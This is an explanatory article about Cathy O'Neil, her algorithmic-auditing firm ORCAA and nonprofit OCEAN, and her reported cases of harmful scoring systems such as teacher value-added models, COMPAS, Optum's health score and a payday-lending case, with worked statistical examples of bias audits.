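# Cathy O'Neil's public commentary on algorithms and AI, and its link to her auditing firm ORCAA

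## Who Cathy O'Neil is and what ORCAA does

Cathy O'Neil is an American mathematician, data scientist and author who writes about how automated decisions harm ordinary people. Her best-known book, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), argues that widespread, secret and harmful statistical models deepen inequality. That year she founded O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, or ORCAA, a firm that examines statistical models for companies, regulators and lawyers.

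Much of her work concerns scoring systems, which are rules or models that turn data about a person into a number. Someone then uses that number to decide how to treat the person, such as whether to interview an applicant or what to charge a driver for insurance. The mathematics can be trivial. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), she pointed out that some of the risk scores judges use in sentencing come from a questionnaire and a little addition.

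An algorithmic audit examines how an automated system works in a particular use, whom it could harm and whether it does. Auditors often check how the system treats protected classes, which are groups the law protects from discrimination based on traits such as race or sex. In its hiring example, ORCAA lists gender, race, national origin and disability.

### From number theory to advertising

O'Neil grew up in Lexington, Massachusetts. The summer she turned 15, she chose mathematics camp over piano camp, according to Amstat News' *Cathy O'Neil* (2023). After earning a doctorate at Harvard, she was a postdoctoral fellow at MIT and then a professor at Barnard College in New York. *Cathy O'Neil*, a speaker biography from the human-resources association SHRM, lists her research field as arithmetic algebraic geometry, a part of number theory that uses geometry to study equations.

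In 2007 O'Neil left Barnard for D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund that trades on mathematical models. *The Rithm Is Gonna Get You* (Burton, 2016) reports that the move tripled her pay. Less than a year later, the market in subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit, collapsed. She then moved to RiskMetrics, which EDUCAUSE's *Cathy O'Neil* describes as a software company that assesses risk for hedge funds and banks. In 2026 she recalled that few people in the business had cared about risk, because the government was bailing them out.

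A technical lesson from that job recurs in O'Neil's later work. Banks commonly measured their exposure with a single figure, "value at risk", the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on five days in a hundred. It doesn't measure how large the losses on those five days could be. Two portfolios can have the same value at risk of $1 million even if one would lose $1.2 million on a bad day and the other $50 million. Traders could therefore concentrate risk in the worst 5% of outcomes and still report a low figure. O'Neil says she saw this gaming firsthand, and she cites it as her reason for monitoring a system with many measures at once.

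O'Neil quit finance in 2011 and became a data scientist at advertising start-ups in New York, where she built models that predicted what people would buy and click on. She also joined Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against the power of large financial firms, and ran a working group at Columbia University that lasted about ten years. She says her colleagues there taught her to ask who holds power and who usually suffers from bias.

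She began to ask those questions about her own field. She told the Los Angeles Times in December 2016 that for-profit colleges were using tailored advertising to find vulnerable single black mothers, promise them a better life and load them with debt for a useless education. O'Neil worked in the industry that helped these colleges find customers, not for a college itself. Her account describes from the inside how the targeting operated, but it does not measure how many women it hurt.

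When O'Neil proposed a book attacking data science, her agent asked why she should be the one to write it. She first co-wrote a textbook, *Doing Data Science* (2013), partly as a credential. She was also working as an independent consultant, and in a payday-lending case for the Illinois Attorney General she learned how much a company's own data can reveal about how it treats customers. She was frustrated that the measure of harm that had persuaded the judge went out of use after the case, because she thought every lender should have to report it each quarter.

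### The lesson of the AAA ratings

In *Frontier AI Cannot Be Audited*, an essay from autumn 2026, O'Neil writes that she started ORCAA because she wanted auditing to have better standards than credit rating had before 2008. Investment banks were then bundling thousands of home loans into securities and selling them to investors. Few buyers could inspect the loans, so they relied on rating agencies, whose top grade, AAA, signalled that default was very unlikely. The bank that issued a security paid the agency's fee, and an agency that graded strictly could lose the business to a more generous rival. O'Neil writes that the banks "essentially bought AAA ratings" on very questionable securities.

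She thinks the ratings made the crisis worse. She told the Super Data Science Podcast that they were "mathematical lies" that propped up the housing market until it became a huge bubble. A rating that the rated party pays for can leave people in more danger than no rating would. Without one, an investor might have asked about the loans or demanded a higher return, but the AAA grade removed the reason to ask, and money kept flowing into bad mortgages.

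Audits could go the same way. An employer that buys a clean report on its hiring software can show it to regulators and rejected applicants, and may then use the software more widely than it otherwise would. The summary of Frazier and O'Neil (2026), in *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill*, lists a "false sense of security" among the risks of auditing. O'Neil said in July 2026 that some of her competitors "will just literally write whatever you want to hear for a fee". She named none of them and gave no example, and she competes with them for work, so the claim needs evidence beyond her word.

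As a safeguard, O'Neil wants every third-party auditor to publish its definition of fairness and the code that measures it, so that others can dispute them. The results of an audit could stay private. Publication would help expose worthless tests, but the client would still choose and pay the auditor, the same arrangement that corrupted the ratings.

### ORCAA's business

O'Neil announced ORCAA on her blog on 22 July 2016, some weeks before the book came out, in a post titled *Auditing Algorithms* (O'Neil, 2016). Ten years later, she remembered starting the company in October. At the time of the post, she had a web page and a legal filing but no clients, and she asked her readers to suggest auditing methods. She planned for ORCAA to begin as a consultancy and, if all went well, become "a more formal auditing firm, with open methodologies and toolkits".

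O'Neil later said in Digital Insurance's *'Cannibalizing their own industry'* that she basically invented the notion of an algorithmic audit. Her earlier statements don't support that. In the launch post, she wrote that she was reading up on the field, which she called small. That December, she discussed an audit of COMPAS, a criminal risk score, by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, though she thought it had not gone far enough.

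ORCAA has had two aims from early on. According to its entry in Devex's directory of development organisations, *O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, Inc. (ORCAA)*, the firm helps organisations to plan for "their litigation and reputation risk" and to use algorithms fairly, and it also sets rigorous standards for the new field of auditing. These aims can conflict, because a client that fears a lawsuit would like reassurance, and a rigorous standard may not provide it.

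ORCAA's main product is an audit of one system in one use. The audit ends with a report on the most serious risks and how to measure and reduce them. MIT Technology Review's *This company audits algorithms to see how biased they are* (2019) describes a broad inquiry that covers the people who programmed the software and the data that trained it. ORCAA rejects a universal checklist, arguing that the same tool can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

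A second service, Pilot, is a cloud platform that measures bias in data from live use or tests. Many companies do not record the race or sex of the people they score, so Pilot infers these characteristics statistically. ORCAA never sees identifying details, and the client never sees the inference about any individual. Employers can use the results for the annual bias audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires of automated hiring tools. ORCAA describes Pilot as proprietary, with a patent pending, which is hard to reconcile with O'Neil's call for auditors to post their code. The firm does, however, publish a mock audit report showing what a client would get.

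The firm also advises on governing and buying AI, trains audit teams, and designs what O'Neil calls "cockpits", which are sets of measures, each used to detect one way a deployed system can fail. It works with the Duke Institute for Health Innovation to help health software makers meet a federal reporting rule from December 2023.

ORCAA lists a small staff. O'Neil is chief executive. Tom Adams, a lawyer who has testified as an expert on the financial crisis, is chief operating officer and general counsel. Jacob (Jake) Appel, the chief strategist, designs tests and previously ran policy experiments for state and local governments. Nine affiliates provide outside expertise, and they include Deborah Raji, who researches bias in facial recognition, the data journalist Meredith Broussard, and O'Neil's mother Betty, a computer scientist.

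ORCAA's clients have ranged from Fortune 500 companies to nonprofits and public agencies, according to the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Cathy O'Neil*. O'Neil says the systems she has audited include ones used for insurance premiums, mortgage rates, student loans, hiring, dating and home searches. Amstat News also reports work for the insurance regulators of Colorado and Washington, DC, which wanted rules for enforcing anti-discrimination law. She has also worked on class actions and for state attorneys general. ORCAA therefore earns money both from companies that want to avoid lawsuits and from lawyers who bring them. In 2016, O'Neil told the Los Angeles Times that she would sign a non-disclosure agreement for a client that used an algorithm, and would be equally willing to help a group of people prove that an algorithm had judged them unfairly.

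O'Neil recommends algorithm audits, and her firm sells them. She has been open about this. In *Facebook's Algorithms Are Too Big to Fix*, published in October 2021, she introduced herself as "someone who makes a living auditing algorithms". In *What should be done about Facebook's algorithms?* (2021), she called for outside monitoring through several measures of each harm, updated daily or weekly, which closely resembles the cockpits in ORCAA's catalogue. In 2026 she advised people in Massachusetts who were considering a law to require third-party audits, and urged them to word it strongly because of her cheaper competitors. A strict law might well protect the public, but it would also bring ORCAA business, so her estimates of how much auditing society needs require support from evidence provided by people who do not sell it.

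### Weak demand and the founding of OCEAN

O'Neil had assumed that companies would hire her once they learned that their hiring software might break anti-discrimination law, but in December 2016 she still had "zero clients". Early on she also warned executives at Optum, a large health-services company, that their algorithms might be racist, and by her account they declined to pay for help. She said in 2016 that companies preferred not to know, and that only legal danger, a threat to their reputation or overwhelming public demand would change that.

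Her account of 2025 fits the prediction. She says ORCAA's private clients disappeared after Donald Trump's re-election, because most had come to her out of fear of regulators or lawsuits. Federal agencies also stopped working with the firm on these matters. She has given no figures for the loss, and cheaper rivals may have taken some of the business. If she is right about the cause, voluntary demand for audits depends heavily on the threat of enforcement. She now puts some hope in Illinois and Connecticut laws that take effect in 2027.

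Around the same time, a TikTok representative wrote to her for the third time, asking for help defending a lawsuit over harm to young women. O'Neil refused again. She wanted to work for the plaintiffs instead, but realised that they could seldom afford her. So she founded OCEAN, the ORCAA Collaborative Expert Assistance Network, a nonprofit that supplies data analysis to lawyers for people harmed by algorithms. Typically, it works out what data the lawyers should demand from a company, then tests whether one client's injury recurs across a whole group. OCEAN avoids the flaw she saw in the AAA ratings, because the company being examined doesn't pay the examiner. It depends instead on charitable foundations, and O'Neil says that raising money from them is hard.

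### Her books, columns and broadcasts

O'Neil's oldest outlet is her blog, mathbabe. She was already writing it when she live-blogged the Columbia course that became *Doing Data Science*. She also started the Lede Program in data journalism at Columbia, and according to New America's *Cathy O'Neil*, she appears every week on Slate Money, a finance podcast. Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* came out in September 2016, became a bestseller, and won the Mathematical Association of America's Euler Book Prize in 2019.

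Her column for Bloomberg's opinion section, then called Bloomberg View, began in January 2017. Readers congratulated her on a "great first story" and a new job in comments on her 24 January blog notice, *Bloomberg View!* (O'Neil, 2017). Over the following years she wrote about Amazon's facial recognition, China's AI ambitions and the rationing of Covid vaccines, which she treated as a set of algorithms for deciding who is important and who is most at risk. It is unclear when the column ended, but it ran until at least 9 October 2021, when a newspaper reprinted her piece on monitoring Facebook. The University of Virginia's profile, which postdates her 2022 book, still lists her as a regular contributor to Bloomberg Opinion, but the biography accompanying her July 2026 podcast interview omits Bloomberg.

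Also in 2017, she spoke on the main stage of the TED conference. She recalled that people in the audience told her technology was happening for them and would make them more productive, while the teachers and truckers she had interviewed for her book felt it was happening to them. In a late 2018 blog post, O'Neil complained about constant travel for paid talks, foreign book tours and ORCAA's business.

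O'Neil said in Publishers Weekly's *The Blame Game* (2022) that by January 2022 she no longer thought of herself "as a mathematician so much as a communicator". She was discussing her book *The Shame Machine*, published that year. In it, she argues that companies profit from shame, either by shaming customers into buying diets and skin creams or, like social media firms, by building platforms where users shame one another. She considers shaming fair only when its target has a choice about the conduct and the means to respond, so she thinks it should be aimed mainly at the powerful.

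O'Neil considered writing a sequel to *Weapons of Math Destruction* but chose audio instead, because a book takes her about four years and she expected changes in AI to make it outdated by then. On 3 January 2026, she announced a weekly podcast with ORCAA's Jake Appel, a project of OCEAN, in *New podcast!! AI Skeptics* (O'Neil, 2026). Five episodes were already out. In episodes of about half an hour, they question the costs and claims of AI without opposing the technology outright. Guests have included the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and James Maroney, the state senator behind Connecticut's AI law, and Tom Adams of ORCAA appears often. O'Neil has left social media altogether because she does not like "working for those people", and she now uses mathbabe mostly to post links to new episodes.

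## Reported cases of harmful scoring systems

O'Neil argues against scoring systems mostly through cases. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* and in later columns and talks, she describes the people each system harmed and looks for what the systems have in common. In 2016 she told the Los Angeles Times that the most dangerous ones have three characteristics: scale, secrecy and the capacity to do harm. She calls a system with all three a "weapon of math destruction". The Python Software Foundation (2017) gave a fuller definition from the book, in which such a system makes important decisions about many people, is opaque and unaccountable, and is destructive.

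These tests can cover things that few people would group together, such as political polls and scores that lengthen prison sentences. In the same 2016 interview, O'Neil counted polls as weapons of math destruction because voters who expect an easy win may stay at home.

By July 2026 she had changed the list, telling the Super Data Science Podcast that algorithms are terrifying when they are secret, when nobody in particular has to check them or answer for mistakes, and when people cannot opt out. An outsider can often find out whether people may refuse or appeal a score, while proving harm usually requires the owner's data. The new criteria are therefore easier to apply, but meeting them does not prove harm, because a secret and compulsory score might still be accurate.

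O'Neil says a flow chart or a simple regression can do as much damage as an advanced model, because its power comes from how an institution uses the result. In *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (2017), she gives the example of an Australian welfare system. The government looked for overpaid benefits by assuming that each recipient had earned a steady income all year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months, then nothing while claiming unemployment benefit for the other six, would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, including while on benefit. Letters to recipients rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a month. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

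### Teacher value-added scores

O'Neil's most developed case began in 2011, when a friend who ran a Brooklyn high school told her that a formula was being used to help decide which teachers got tenure. The friend had asked to see it and was told "it's math, you wouldn't understand it". O'Neil told the story in May 2017 in Bloomberg's *Don't Grade Teachers With a Bad Algorithm*.

The formula was a value-added model, which is meant to isolate what a teacher contributed to pupils' test results. Corcoran (2010) explained New York City's version in *Can Teachers be Evaluated by their Students' Test Scores?* The city predicted each pupil's score from earlier scores and factors such as poverty, disability, absences and class size, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If the model predicts 39 for a pupil and she earns 42, the difference is +3. If it predicts 76 for a classmate who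 earns 72, the difference is −4. The average of these differences across the class is the teacher's value added, which the city turned into a percentile rank among comparable teachers.

One class is a small sample. Suppose pupils typically score 10 points above or below their predictions for reasons unrelated to the teacher. Averaging over 25 pupils divides that noise by the square root of 25, leaving about 2 points. If teachers' real effects also differ by about 2 points, luck affects a teacher's rank as much as skill does. Averaging also does not remove the effect of events that affect the whole class, such as an illness or a dog barking on test day.

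Corcoran measured the uncertainty in reports on more than 12,700 New York teachers. With one year of data, a teacher's range of plausible ranks averaged 61 percentile points in mathematics and 66 in English. A mathematics teacher might, for example, rank anywhere from the 30th percentile to the 91st. Using all available years of data narrowed the averages to 34 and 44 points.

O'Neil's book gives the example of Tim Clifford, a New York English teacher whose score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, although he had not changed how he taught. She often calls the model little better than a random number generator, which slightly overstates how noisy the scores were. Gary Rubinstein, a mathematics teacher whose plots Ravitch (2012) publicised in *Gary Rubinstein Skewers VAM*, looked at 5,675 elementary teachers who each had two scores for the same pupils in the same year. According to the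 AI Incident Database, he found that the two scores differed by 22 points on average, and by 40 or more for about one teacher in six. Two percentiles drawn at random would differ by 33 points on average, so the scores were very noisy but carried some information.

Researchers disagree about how much value-added scores reflect teaching. Economists who matched New York school records with tax filings found that pupils of high-scoring teachers later earned more, while a replication in North Carolina judged the long-run results too fragile for strong conclusions. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* applied common value-added models to pupils' height, which teachers cannot affect. The estimated "effects" on height varied nearly as much as those on test scores, and most of the variation in the height estimates was spurious.

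O'Neil's book describes Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, DC, who had excellent reviews but lost her job when the city dismissed 206 low-rated teachers. In Mathematica's *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, a builder of the city's value-added model replied that the value-added score was never the only measure. It made up half of a teacher's evaluation at first and 35% later, and only about 20% of teachers had such a score. Anyone could also read the technical reports, which counts against O'Neil's description of the model as a closely guarded secret.

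O'Neil answered the "one of many measures" defence well by pointing out that districts introduced the score so that it would affect the outcome. The score can also matter more than its official weight suggests. If classroom observers give nearly every teacher the same mark, a value-added score worth half the total will decide almost the whole ranking.

The closest official examination of her complaint came in Houston. The school district bought its scores from the software company SAS for $680,000 a year, according to Kappan. SAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, divided the difference by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) and sorted the result into one of five ratings. A result from −1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference", and anything under −2 meant "well below". Andrew Dewey, a history teacher and one of those who sued the district,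 fell from its top merit award to "no detectable difference" in a year, according to Ravitch's *The Story of Houston Teachers Suing District's Test-Based Evaluation System* (2014). He had taught similar students in the same way both years. Such falls are common after an exceptional result on any noisy measure.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) allowed only one of the teachers' claims to go to trial, that the district denied them due process. Due process means a fair chance to contest a decision before a public body takes away something they have a right to, in this case their jobs. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, and the district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher. The district also would not promptly correct a wrong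 score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change every other teacher's result.

The judge dismissed the other claims, including that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational way of judging teachers. The Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods, and the teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. The ruling therefore supports O'Neil's criticism of secrecy but offers little support for her criticism of accuracy. Her column that month reported that the Houston teachers had won their lawsuit, when they had won only the right to continue it. The case never reached trial. Education Week (2017) reported in October that the district had settled, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers over "unverifiable" scores. The district had already dropped SAS in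 2016.

### Recidivism scores

O'Neil considers recidivism scores the most frightening systems. They estimate how likely police are to arrest a defendant again, and some judges consult them in sentencing. Courts in 24 states were using such models when her book came out, according to The American Scholar's *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

In a simple version, an official asks about the defendant's record and circumstances and assigns points for the answers, such as two for a first arrest before 18, one for each earlier conviction and one for having no job. A defendant with an early arrest, one conviction and no job gets four. The developer has already looked up what happened to past defendants with four points. If police rearrested 45% of them within two years, the report might label the new defendant "medium risk". The judge cannot tell from this group rate whether this particular defendant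 will be rearrested.

The data also record arrests, which are an imperfect stand-in for crime, as O'Neil noted in WNYC Studios' *Biased Algorithms, Biased World*. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are arrested more often for the same behaviour, and those arrests then count against them on the questionnaire.

For evidence of racial bias, O'Neil relies on ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In *When Algorithms Work Against Us* (2016), she praised the audit as exemplary because anyone could rerun the analysis. ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested within two years, about 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races.

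Both findings can be true. Suppose a score is applied to two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group police rearrest 60% of those marked high risk and 20% of those marked low risk. In the first group, the score marks 500 people as high risk. Of these, 200 are not rearrested, along with 400 of those marked low risk, so one in three of the people not rearrested had been marked high risk. In the second group, the score marks only 200 people as high risk. Of these, 80 are not rearrested, along with 640 of those marked low risk, so the proportion is one in nine. When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both the rearrest rate for each label and the rate of false alarms, so someone has to choose between them.

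Besides objecting to bias in the scores, O'Neil in 2026 called their use in sentencing unconstitutional, arguing that it sends people to prison for crimes they have not committed and may never commit. She had earlier argued at Harvard's Shorenstein Center that a score that changes sentences is "tantamount to a law on the books", and that people have a right to understand their laws. Courts have not agreed so far. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year sentence for a man whom COMPAS had rated high risk, holding that a judge may consider a secret score if it does not determine the outcome. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Houston judge, by contrast, found it hard to believe that any hearing officer could freely ignore a score that the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

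### The Bloomberg columns

O'Neil applied the same argument to the news in her Bloomberg columns. In *How to Manage Our Algorithmic Overlords* (spring 2017), she cited a congressional hearing on the FBI's facial recognition to argue that investigators were using such tools with little oversight or knowledge of their accuracy. In a more hopeful column, *There's inherent sexism in algorithms. Time to make them gender neutral*, she described researchers who had found sexist associations in a machine-learning system and adjusted it to answer test questions in a gender-neutral way.

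The best-known report of a harmful scoring system is Bloomberg's *Amazon's Gender-Biased Algorithm Is Not Alone*, which O'Neil announced on her blog on 16 October 2018 in *The Era of Plausible Deniability in Big Data Continues*. Reuters had just reported that Amazon built a tool to rank job applicants and found that it marked down women. According to Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, the project began in 2014 and ended a year later. The tool had learned from past applications, most of them from men, and it penalised graduates of two women's colleges. In 2017, O'Neil had predicted that a hiring model trained at a company like Fox News would learn to prefer men.

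O'Neil gave Amazon credit for testing its tool and dropping it, but claimed that most companies would rather not know about problems with theirs. She based this on her own sales calls. A senior analyst would call to ask about an audit, and on the second call the company's lawyer would ask what would happen if she found a problem they couldn't fix and someone later sued. "I never get to the third call," she wrote. Her account is believable and explains why evidence is scarce, but it comes from an auditor describing customers who turned her down. It includes no names or numbers and can't support a claim about "most companies". Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so nobody has shown that a woman lost a job because of it.

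O'Neil chose her cases because something had gone wrong, so they show that scoring systems can do serious harm and how it happens, but not how often. Estimating the frequency would require a sample of all such systems, including those that work. In 2016 she said her editor had wanted as much evidence of harm as possible and that it was "really hard to come by", since people rarely learn that a score lost them a job or added years to a sentence. A lack of reported cases is therefore not proof that these systems are safe, though the unreported cases may also differ from the known ones.

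### A study of a health-risk score

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a score that hospitals used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. They compared patients with the same score, using data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital. They had the scores, the patients' records and data on what happened afterwards, which most of O'Neil's cases lack.

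At the level where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, the black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients. This happened because the model was designed to predict how much a patient would cost, and the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Removing the disparity would have raised the black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the developer on a version that also predicted health, their measure of the bias fell by 84%.

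The score came from Optum, whose executives O'Neil says she had warned some years before. She gave a general reason, the history of poor health care for black Americans. She is the only source for the meeting, but the study shows that the warning was justified. The study is also better evidence for auditing than any of her anecdotes, because outsiders with the right data found the bias, traced its cause and showed how to reduce it.

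### Replies from critics and the comparison with human judges

Three writers responded to O'Neil's 2017 essay in Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's online debate forum. The journalist Laura Hudson broadly agreed with her. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, disputed her claim that every algorithm has an ethical dilemma at its heart, giving a checkers program as a counterexample. He noted that all the concrete examples of harm in her essay came from government. He argued that private firms have to worry about competitors and their reputations, so the strictest rules should apply to the state, and the criminal justice system should use only software whose code is public.

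Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute argued that a bank loses money when it turns away good borrowers, so greed should gradually lead it to correct a model that is systematically wrong. He also thought O'Neil sometimes blamed the algorithm for an older injustice. In his view, she had not shown that higher car insurance premiums in high-crime areas misstate the risk, though they may burden the poor.

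The Optum score is a hard case for both men. A private company sold it and had no obvious market incentive to fix it, because it predicted costs well. The error was treating cost as a measure of need, and patients bore the consequences. Sanchez's remedy looks better in hindsight than his diagnosis. He opposed having a regulator approve algorithms in advance and suggested that firms let outside researchers look for harms that don't hurt profits. Something close to that outside review happened with Optum.

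Sanchez and Watney also compared algorithms with the human decisions they replace, arguing that a single biased model is easier to examine and adjust than human bias spread over thousands of private decisions. The best-known evidence is from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. They could see how defendants behaved only if a judge had released them, so they made use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others with similar cases. In their simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

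Real courts have seen much smaller gains, because judges make their own decisions after reading the score. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that releases rose only slightly after Kentucky required risk scores in bail decisions, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that scores in Virginia changed who got longer sentences, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges continued to be lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as risky.

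O'Neil argues that before an institution replaces a human process with an algorithm, it should check which is fairer by running both in parallel on the same cases, and that it should keep comparing them afterwards. In her view, school districts never did this with value-added scores because they could not agree on what good teaching was and wanted to avoid arguing about it. She does not claim that people are fairer than algorithms. In 2016 she said that an audit might find an algorithm racist and still better than the status quo, and she told the Harvard Gazette that she hoped data could one day make sentencing less racist.

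New York is at least a partial exception. The city gave value-added reports to 140 randomly chosen principals, withheld them from another 140, and collected the principals' ratings of their teachers. Corcoran reports that the scores and the ratings tended to agree, and that low-scoring teachers were more likely to leave when their principal had seen the report. The experiment showed that the reports changed decisions, but without an agreed standard of good teaching, it could not show whether the scores or the principals' ratings were more accurate.

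A side-by-side test needs a standard for judging the results, including a view on which mistakes are worse. O'Neil's example is a California group that wanted to use a model to decide which reports of child abuse warranted a caseworker's visit. A false alarm can lead to a child being taken from their family, while a missed case can leave a child with an abuser. O'Neil wants the public to debate how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case before a data scientist writes the code.

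## Evidence from audits and lawsuits

O'Neil relied on interviews and other people's research for most of the cases in her book. But while writing it, she also worked on a lawsuit that gave her access to a company's own records, and that work shaped her idea of what an audit could do.

### The Illinois payday-loan case

Illinois capped interest on certain small loans at 36% a year. The state's Attorney General suspected a payday lender of evading the cap by making borrowers buy a fake insurance product, and O'Neil analysed the lender's data. She told the Super Data Science Podcast that employees questioned under oath claimed to have forgotten how the business ran, so she worked out its rules from the records. With the insurance charge included, the effective yearly interest rate was more than 500%. She also found that borrowers never benefited from the insurance.

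O'Neil did not name the lender, but her description matches Attorney General Lisa Madigan's 2014 suit against All Credit Lenders. Madigan alleged that the company sold borrowers protection against falling behind if they lost their jobs but never provided it, according to the New York Times' *Costly Loans Are Drawing Attention From States* (2014). The minimum payment covered only the interest and the monthly fee, so borrowers who paid the minimum never reduced their debt.

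The size of the fee makes O'Neil's figure plausible. JD Supra's *Payday Lender Pays $3.5M to Illinois AG* puts it at about $11 to $15 every two weeks for each $50 owed. Even at $11, a year of fees on a $50 debt comes to $286, or 572%, before any interest, compared with the $18 the cap would have allowed.

The two sides disagreed about whether the fee was interest. In its court filing, All Credit Lenders (2014) argued that it had complied with state lending law and that an earlier settlement with the state's financial regulator barred a second case. If the fee paid for a real service, the loans might have stayed under the cap. O'Neil's finding that nobody used the insurance therefore mattered as much as her 500% figure, because a charge for protection that borrowers never receive is hard to tell from interest.

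The company settled in 2016, agreeing to stop collecting on accounts with excessive fees, refund customers who had overpaid and make no more loans above 36%, according to NextGen Financial Services Report's *Lenders Beware* (2016). The settlement did not resolve whether the fee legally counted as interest. The refunds came from an agreement between the parties, and no judgment confirmed O'Neil's figure, though she remembers one of her graphs convincing the judge that borrowers should get their money back.

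O'Neil had wanted lenders to keep reporting the measure behind her graph publicly every quarter. Without those reports, another attorney general would have to hire someone to rebuild it with new data. Illinois has since adopted part of the idea. A 2021 law caps the rate on consumer loans at 36% and counts fees for add-on products like this one towards it. This stops lenders from hiding interest in a fee, but a cap does not provide the reports O'Neil wanted. The state had 518 licensed payday-loan stores in 2011 and now has none, according to the Woodstock Institute's *The PLPA Is Still Working; But the Predatory Lenders Strike Back!*

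### Statistical harm

O'Neil says most of the harm that algorithms do is "statistical harm", which an analyst can show across a group but seldom prove for one person. Suppose a fair hiring tool would choose 100 of 1,000 female applicants for interview, and a biased tool chooses 80. The biased tool rejects 920 women, 20 of whom would have had an interview without the bias. A woman picked at random from the 920 has about a 2% chance of being one of those 20, but in a civil case she would usually have to show that she more likely than not lost the interview because of the bias.

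The group's total loss is much easier to establish, and a court can divide compensation among everyone who may have been harmed. But someone must first estimate how many women a fair tool would have chosen.

### Explainable Fairness

ORCAA calls its procedure for making such estimates Explainable Fairness. The auditor picks a protected class and an outcome, such as getting an interview, and measures the difference between groups. If the difference is large, the auditor asks whether a legitimate factor explains it, adjusts for that factor and measures again. ORCAA regards any large difference that remains unexplained as a problem.

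In the following invented example, a hiring tool favours applicants who hold a professional credential.

| Applicants | Number | Interviews | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the credential | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Men without it | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| All men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Women with the credential | 200 | 48 | 24% |
| Women without it | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| All women | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

Women get interviews at 0.40 times the rate of men. US regulators use a "four-fifths rule" as a practical test of hiring methods, and a ratio below 0.80 suggests that the method harms the group with the lower rate. This tool fails badly overall, but it just passes after an adjustment for the credential, because the ratio is 0.80 both among applicants who have it (24 to 30) and among those who don't (4 to 5).

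The adjustment leaves 20 interviews unexplained. At the men's rates, the 200 women with the credential would have received 60 interviews and the other 800 would have received 40, making 100 in all. Women received 120 fewer interviews than men, and the credential accounts for 100 of these. With 2,000 applicants, a standard test would give about a 7% chance that luck alone would produce an unexplained gap at least this large. With 20,000 applicants and the same rates, luck would almost never produce the proportionally larger gap. Small employers can therefore discriminate without leaving clear statistical evidence.

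The result depends heavily on whether the credential is a legitimate factor. A hospital has to ask nurses for a licence. If an employer asks for a credential out of habit and the job doesn't need it, the 100 "explained" interviews are part of the harm too. In the slide presentation *Explainable Fairness*, O'Neil (2022) proposed that the industry argue for each factor and the regulator weigh that factor's benefits against the difference it causes.

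Her main example there is car insurance. The outcome is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays out divided by the premiums it collects. If drivers in one racial group get back $600 in claims for every $1,000 they pay, and those in another get back $700, the first group is paying more for the same amount of risk. This partly answers Julian Sanchez's objection that high premiums in poor areas may simply reflect high risk, because the ratio compares premiums with actual losses.

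The insurer might reply that credit scores explain the difference. O'Neil's test divides how well the credit score predicts the loss ratio by how well race predicts the credit score. If credit scores account for 2% of the variation in loss ratios and race accounts for 10% of the variation in credit scores, the result is 0.2. A low result suggests that the factor is more a stand-in for race than a measure of cost. To stop an insurer from proposing factors until the gap disappears, O'Neil also wanted to limit how well all the accepted factors together could predict race.

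The slides leave the pass marks blank. Commenting on them, ORCAA's Jacob Appel predicted that insurers would insist on including the value of the car, and thought regulators would have to allow it even if it was closely linked to race. "But we need to figure this out," he added. *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024), a law review article, developed the method. A year later, ORCAA's slides for the California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025) still labelled the step of choosing factors "negotiate". The arithmetic is transparent, but the negotiation favours whoever knows the business best, usually the company.

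### The Ethical Matrix and the cockpit

ORCAA uses another tool, the Ethical Matrix, to decide what to measure. It is a grid that lists the people a system affects along one side and their concerns along the other. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), a statement for a US Senate forum, explains how to fill it in. The auditor chooses one use of the system, asks each group how the system could fail them, then checks which concerns are real and which are most urgent. For example, job applicants might worry about being rejected without explanation, while the employer might worry about missing good candidates.

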